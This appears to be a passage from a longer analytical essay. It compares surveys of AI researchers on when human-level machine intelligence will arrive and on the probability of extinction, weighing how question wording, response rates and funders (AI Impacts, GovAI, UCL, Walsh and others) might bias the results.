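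Wording affects the timelines too. AI Impacts asks half its respondents when HLMI will reach a given probability, such as 50%, and asks the other half how likely HLMI is to exist by a given year. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years when asked the first way and within 34 years when asked the second. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the 17-year difference comes from the wording. It is larger than the 13-year shift in the survey's overall forecast between 2022 and 2023.

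The headline date of 2047 combines answers to both versions of the question. A team that used only one version could have reported a much earlier or later date without doing anything improper. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that there was no clear guidance on which version gives more accurate forecasts.

Asking about jobs rather than tasks makes an even bigger difference. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labour", which means that machines can do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI, although the two sound nearly the same. Some of the difference may arise because respondents first had to estimate when particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated. The gaps between the four surveys' main HLMI dates are all much smaller than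 69 years.

### Objections to AI Impacts' wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some questions told respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

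The assumption that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist doesn't seem to have produced the 5%, since AI Impacts got medians of 5% or 10% from the questions that leave it out. The question that assumes HLMI had a mean of 9% for an extremely bad outcome, lower than the 16.2% mean for the question about extinction or disempowerment at any time, which doesn't assume it. If the assumption were inflating the answers, the first mean should be higher.

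The format may explain this. Three of the first question's five outcomes are neutral or good, while the second mentions only a catastrophe. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about FRI's plans, describes how people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. So there is some support for Dietterich's broader complaint that the survey is written from the perspective of existential risk, but none for the complaint about the assumption.

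Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. That is partly unfair, because the survey defines HLMI, one version of the extinction question sets a limit of 100 years, and another specifies a cause, humans' inability to control AI. The version that specifies a cause had a median of 10%, twice that of the more general question, so more detail might have produced higher estimates.

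Grace accepts part of this criticism. The FAQ says that it is unclear what respondents had in mind, that some wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

Van Erven also thought that questions like these draw attention away from more urgent problems. Grace answered that at least one survey should ask about existential risk, though not to the exclusion of everything else. The 2023 survey did ask about the other harms van Erven cares about, even if the headlines didn't cover them. Of eleven possible scenarios, respondents were most concerned about false information such as deepfakes, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. Half of the respondents saw questions about such harms before any mention of extinction.

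Dietterich also doubted that many respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Grace mostly agrees and says the forecasts are rough guesses, but argues that they are worth collecting. People used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried, and Grace says a survey can test that claim even if the forecasts are poor.

Neither set of objections explains why AI Impacts' results differ from GovAI's or Müller and Bostrom's, because all three teams used almost the same five-outcome question. The three surveys could therefore agree even if that question is biased.

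### Who replied

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, compared with 17% in 2022. GovAI got replies from 20% of the people it contacted and used forecasts from 11%. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 31%. The XPT has no comparable rate because it recruited volunteers partly through an open call.

These response rates aren't unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But the results could still be biased if researchers who are worried about AI are more likely to reply.

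AI Impacts keeps its invitation vague to try to prevent people's views on risk from affecting whether they respond. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Müller and Bostrom were less careful. Although their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" so that people wouldn't associate the questionnaire with a particular camp, their letter told recipients that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

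Researchers might also recognise the organisers, which could affect who replies. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts and none at all. The logo combinations all got response rates of 8% to 9% before the later reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too. Similar response rates also don't prove that the same kinds of people replied, because a logo could attract some worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

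Respondents with little prior interest in the subject provide a better check. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Researchers who took the survey because they feared AI therefore can't explain the 5% median.

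This check misses sceptics who declined to take part, as Dietterich did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, also refused Müller and Bostrom's poll, calling it "such a biased questionnaire". When AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain themselves in 2024, only 12 did. Two of them objected to what such research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Based on this tiny poll, Grace says such objections could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, but doubts the share is that high and thinks the effect on the results would be small even if it were.

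The 2023 results allow a rough test of that. In that survey, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and the median would drop below 5% if that share passed half. Suppose 10% of non-respondents were objectors who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents. The overall share below 5% would then be about 47%, so Grace is right that the median would stay at 5%. If objectors made up one in six non-respondents, the share would reach half and the median would fall, perhaps to something like GovAI's 2%. Two out of 12 is also one in six, but a dozen volunteers are far too few to give a reliable rate.

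People who start a survey can also give up partway. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so dropouts could hardly have changed the results. In 2022, only 73% did. Of that year's 738 respondents, 559 answered the question about HLMI's long-run impact, and on average they gave an extremely bad outcome a 14% chance. If the other 179 had all answered 0%, the mean would have been about 11%. Dropouts therefore can't account for most of the 2022 figure, but in this extreme case they would account for more than half of the drop from 14% to 9% in 2023.

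AI Impacts also compared the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher risk estimates, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

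Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 non-respondents, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, to press them to answer, and three did. They left out the AGI group because it appeared "already biased in the opposite direction". The two who replied from the most-cited group expected HLMI about 25 years before that group's median, which gives no sign that sceptics about timelines had avoided the survey. But three replies can't show much, and the comparison covered only dates, not risk.

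All of these checks concern who answered, so they can't rule out a funder's influence on the wording or the choice of topic. AI Impacts randomly varies the wording of its extinction questions, but nearly every respondent gets some version of them. Comparing the versions shows whether small changes in wording matter. A team with different donors might have started by simply asking researchers what worried them about AI, and the comparison can't show how many would then have brought up extinction.

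### Why accuracy can't settle it yet

If one group had a much better forecasting record, its risk estimates might deserve more trust. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by then. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

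The experts did do better on AI, though both groups underestimated its progress. Across three language-model benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. For the Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

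The scoring does not show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep AI under control. Before the scoring, Karger told 80,000 Hours that the most and least worried participants had given similar short-run forecasts, so the outcomes were unlikely to show which group was more accurate.

Very small probabilities are also hard to score. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance and doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% and one who said one in a million will score about the same. Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups, since both could be too high or too low. The same applies to gaps between surveys, where an outlying estimate isn't necessarily the biased one.

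The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. It includes questions on the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and on how much of the US economy comes from software and information services. Those outcomes may be more useful than benchmark scores for judging the dispute over AI's economic effects.

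## Surveys paid for by others

Forecasting records can't yet show whose risk estimates deserve more trust, so a more direct test for funder bias is to compare AI Impacts' results with a survey of AI researchers that someone else paid for. A fair comparison needs a funder outside the EA network, similar respondents and the same question. The question matters as much as the funder, since a change of wording alone moved AI Impacts' HLMI date by 17 years. No survey found so far meets all three conditions on the risk of catastrophe, but one comes close on timelines.

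### The University College London survey

The largest candidate is a survey of 4,260 AI researchers that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in the summer of 2024. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) gives the main results, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers about risk.

The money came from British public bodies. O'Donovan and colleagues list Responsible AI UK and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council as funders of the wider project, with additional support from the Economic and Social Research Council and UCL itself. None of these has a clear tie to EA.

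Public funders can have preferences too. The survey was part of a project called Public Voices in AI, and the paper ends by recommending more dialogue with the public and more work on present harms, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Anyone as suspicious of UCL's funders as the critics are of AI Impacts' could argue that this conclusion suited the people who paid for the survey.

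UCL's respondents resemble AI Impacts' but are a broader group. The UCL team collected papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related sections of the preprint site arXiv and emailed 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random. AI Impacts wrote only to people who had published at six leading venues. UCL's list therefore included more people at the edges of the field, such as social scientists who study AI, though three-quarters of the respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI.

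AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for UCL. The two UCL figures differ because they count different things. Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). AI Impacts also complains that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The reason may be harmless, as the 2026 paper suggests that the team kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form.

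AI Impacts' 15% response rate includes the few people who dropped out partway, so the fairest comparison is probably with 7.6%, about half as high. The UCL team sent two reminders but did not pay anyone to take part, and they accept that the people who replied are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

A bigger obstacle is that the UCL team chose not to ask for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its format hides their uncertainty and excludes other ways of describing risk. The UCL team had respondents pick harms from a list borrowed from a British public survey and answer in their own words the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three labels.

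Only 3.4% of the answers, about 126, were labelled "existential risk". The most common label was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Some related worries had their own labels: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of the answers, or less if some answers had two of the labels. At least one disempowerment answer, about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, describes an outcome that AI Impacts' extinction question would have counted.

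### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

Karanam, a member of the UCL team, wrote *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The data don't support that conclusion, because the question asked for one greatest worry, and a person can be concerned about extinction while being more concerned about something else.

Suppose 100 researchers answer both surveys. Three name extinction as their greatest worry, and they put its probability at 50%. The other 97 name worries such as misinformation or lost jobs. Of these, 30 put the probability of extinction at 1%, 30 at 5% and 37 at 10%. The median of all 100 answers is 5%. UCL would correctly report that 3% of researchers worry most about extinction, and AI Impacts would correctly report a median risk of 5%.

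If the 97 respondents who didn't name extinction all lowered their answers to 0.1%, the median would drop to 0.1%, but the share who name extinction would still be 3%. The UCL figure is a share of people and the AI Impacts figure is a probability, so neither can be calculated from the other, even if everyone responded.

Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might still name misinformation as a top worry because it is already happening. Doubts about AGI could also make respondents less likely to name extinction. Among UCL's respondents, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive has little reason to name an AI takeover as a top worry, but could still give a bad outcome a 10% chance in AI Impacts' main question, where respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist.

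People also express more concern when asked about it directly than when given an open-ended question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The same people could easily produce both that 78% and the 3.4%. Field ran the survey during the ERA Fellowship, a summer fellowship in AI safety that also paid for it, so it isn't an outside check on AI Impacts.

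The UCL and AI Impacts surveys agree on some points. Disinformation was among the three harms UCL's respondents picked most often from the list, and false information was the top concern in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. About 87% of UCL's respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and AI Impacts' respondents gave more than half their probability to good outcomes.

The UCL survey, which had different donors from AI Impacts', is most useful for judging the choice of topic. It asked an open question, and about one in thirty researchers brought up extinction. AI Impacts' results can't show how many would have done so unprompted. The UCL result gives some support to the complaint that surveys like AI Impacts' give extinction more prominence than researchers would. It doesn't show that donors chose the question in either case. The UCL team works in science and technology studies,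 a field that tends to distrust expert predictions, and would probably have avoided asking for them whoever was paying.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

People were already using one survey to rebut another in 2016. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that Bostrom's poll with Müller, which Bostrom had cited in *Superintelligence*, reflected what leading researchers thought. In March that year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) emailed a single question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field.

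The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked the fellows when they thought we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never come.

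The AI Impacts page lists no funder, and a one-question email may not have needed one. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review, where the headline was that experts don't think superintelligent AI threatens humanity. He combined the last two groups and, according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, reported that 92% considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". One fellow had commented: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

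Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken the poll himself and answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted that as evidence that he saw no danger. They argued that a risk can deserve attention even if it is more than 25 years away, and gave climate change as an example.

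Dafoe was hardly neutral, since he co-wrote the paper on AI Impacts' 2016 survey and later worked on GovAI's survey. But he and Russell were right that the dates are compatible. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 as the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI, and they expected superintelligence to take up to 30 years more. In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041, so most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents would probably have chosen the same answer as most of Etzioni's.

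Dafoe and Russell were less careful in how they reported estimates of risk. They wrote that more than half of the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely "on balance bad". The same group's mean estimate for existential catastrophe alone was 8%.

The two polls differ more on whether it will ever happen. A quarter of Etzioni's fellows answered "never", compared with seven of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, or 4%. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, so some gap is to be expected, but the fellows may also have been more sceptical. Dafoe and Russell cite only the 75% of fellows who think superintelligence is coming.

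Etzioni gave them a friendly reply, apologising for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but said that they still differed on many details. He also told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years or more, which is not far from the dates in the poll he had set out to rebut.

### Timelines from other teams

The nearest thing to a fair comparison comes from the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh. Like Etzioni, he suspected that Müller and Bostrom had asked too many AGI enthusiasts. In *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018), Walsh credits three funders, none of them an EA donor: the European Research Council and its Australian counterpart, which are public science funders, and the US Air Force's Asian Office of Aerospace Research and Development.

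In January and February 2017, Walsh asked 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists Müller and Bostrom's HLMI question, keeping their definition. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the roboticists. Walsh also asked 548 readers of a news article about AI and poker. Their median was 2039, almost the same as the 2040 from Müller and Bostrom's supposed experts.

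AI Impacts also got 2061 in its survey the year before, and GovAI got 2060 in 2019. So on timelines, a survey with no EA funding gave nearly the same date as two surveys by the teams under suspicion.

Walsh's survey and AI Impacts' asked different questions, which makes the match between their results a little less neat. Walsh's definition of HLMI was easier to meet, which should have produced an earlier date. But his respondents first had to judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, and thinking about particular jobs may lead people to give later dates. These two effects could have cancelled out. AI Impacts' respondents who got the question in Müller and Bostrom's format had a plain median of 2057, still only four years from Walsh's. Walsh doesn't report how many people he invited, so his response rate is unknown, and he didn't ask about catastrophe.

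*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) names no funder. Gruetzemacher had given a seminar at GovAI and was visiting Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for this work, and the paper thanks Baobao Zhang for comments. These ties make it risky to count the survey as an outside check.

A 2018 survey of people approached at random at three AI conferences got 164 complete responses from 406 invitations. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI systems could collectively do 90% of the tasks people are paid for by about 2043, 25 years after the survey, and 99% by about 2068. For a single broadly capable system, the median date for 90% was around 2051. GovAI's date for machines that beat the median worker at more than 90% of tasks was 2060, which is 9 years later than the single-system date and 17 years later than the date for AI systems collectively.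 If this difference is meaningful, it suggests that GovAI's respondents were more cautious.

As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, answers differed by conference. The 45 respondents (out of 164) from the conference on human-level AI gave significantly earlier dates than the rest in all but the easiest of the five scenarios.

| Survey | Funder outside the EA network? | Similar respondents? | Same question on risk? | Same question on timelines? |
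|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Etzioni, 2016 | None named | More senior | No | No |
| Walsh, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, Müller and Bostrom's |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | None named | Mostly | No | Close to GovAI's |

Two well-known surveys from 2025 can't be used to compare forecasts by funder because, as O'Donovan and colleagues describe them, neither asked for a probability of catastrophe or a date for HLMI. In one, by an AAAI panel, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In the other, the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts how they felt about AI's effects on society and about regulation.

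### What safety leaders believe

Another way to test AI Impacts' 5% is to compare it with the views of the people its critics suspect it of serving. In February 2026, organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34% and the lowest answer was 5%.

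AI Impacts' closest question, the 2023 version with a 100-year limit, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The medians from the XPT's AI experts (3%) and the GovAI survey (2%) were lower still, though those teams asked about somewhat different outcomes. The safety leaders also expect AGI much sooner, with a median year of 2033 for a 50% chance. LEAP's experts said 2050 in the same spring, assuming AGI arrives this century.

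The 25% is only roughly comparable with AI Impacts' figure, because the summit's question covered every cause of extinction and part of the answer may reflect nuclear war or pandemics. The respondents were also a very select group, since few people who think the risk is tiny go on to lead organisations that work on it. That selection makes them a useful benchmark for the safety community's views. If AI Impacts, GovAI and FRI had simply been collecting those views, because of whom they reached or how they worded the question, their medians should have been near 25%, but they were 5% or less.

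A smaller upward bias is still possible. If the median researcher really puts the risk at 2%, and a slanted question or sample raised the result to 5%, the bias would have more than doubled the estimate, but the result would still be only a fifth of the safety leaders' figure. The comparison would look the same if 5% were accurate.

A donor who wanted to alarm the public also wouldn't need a survey result as high as 25%. A 5% chance of extinction is frightening enough, and it is more persuasive coming from thousands of ordinary AI researchers than a higher number would be from 59 people who already work on the problem.
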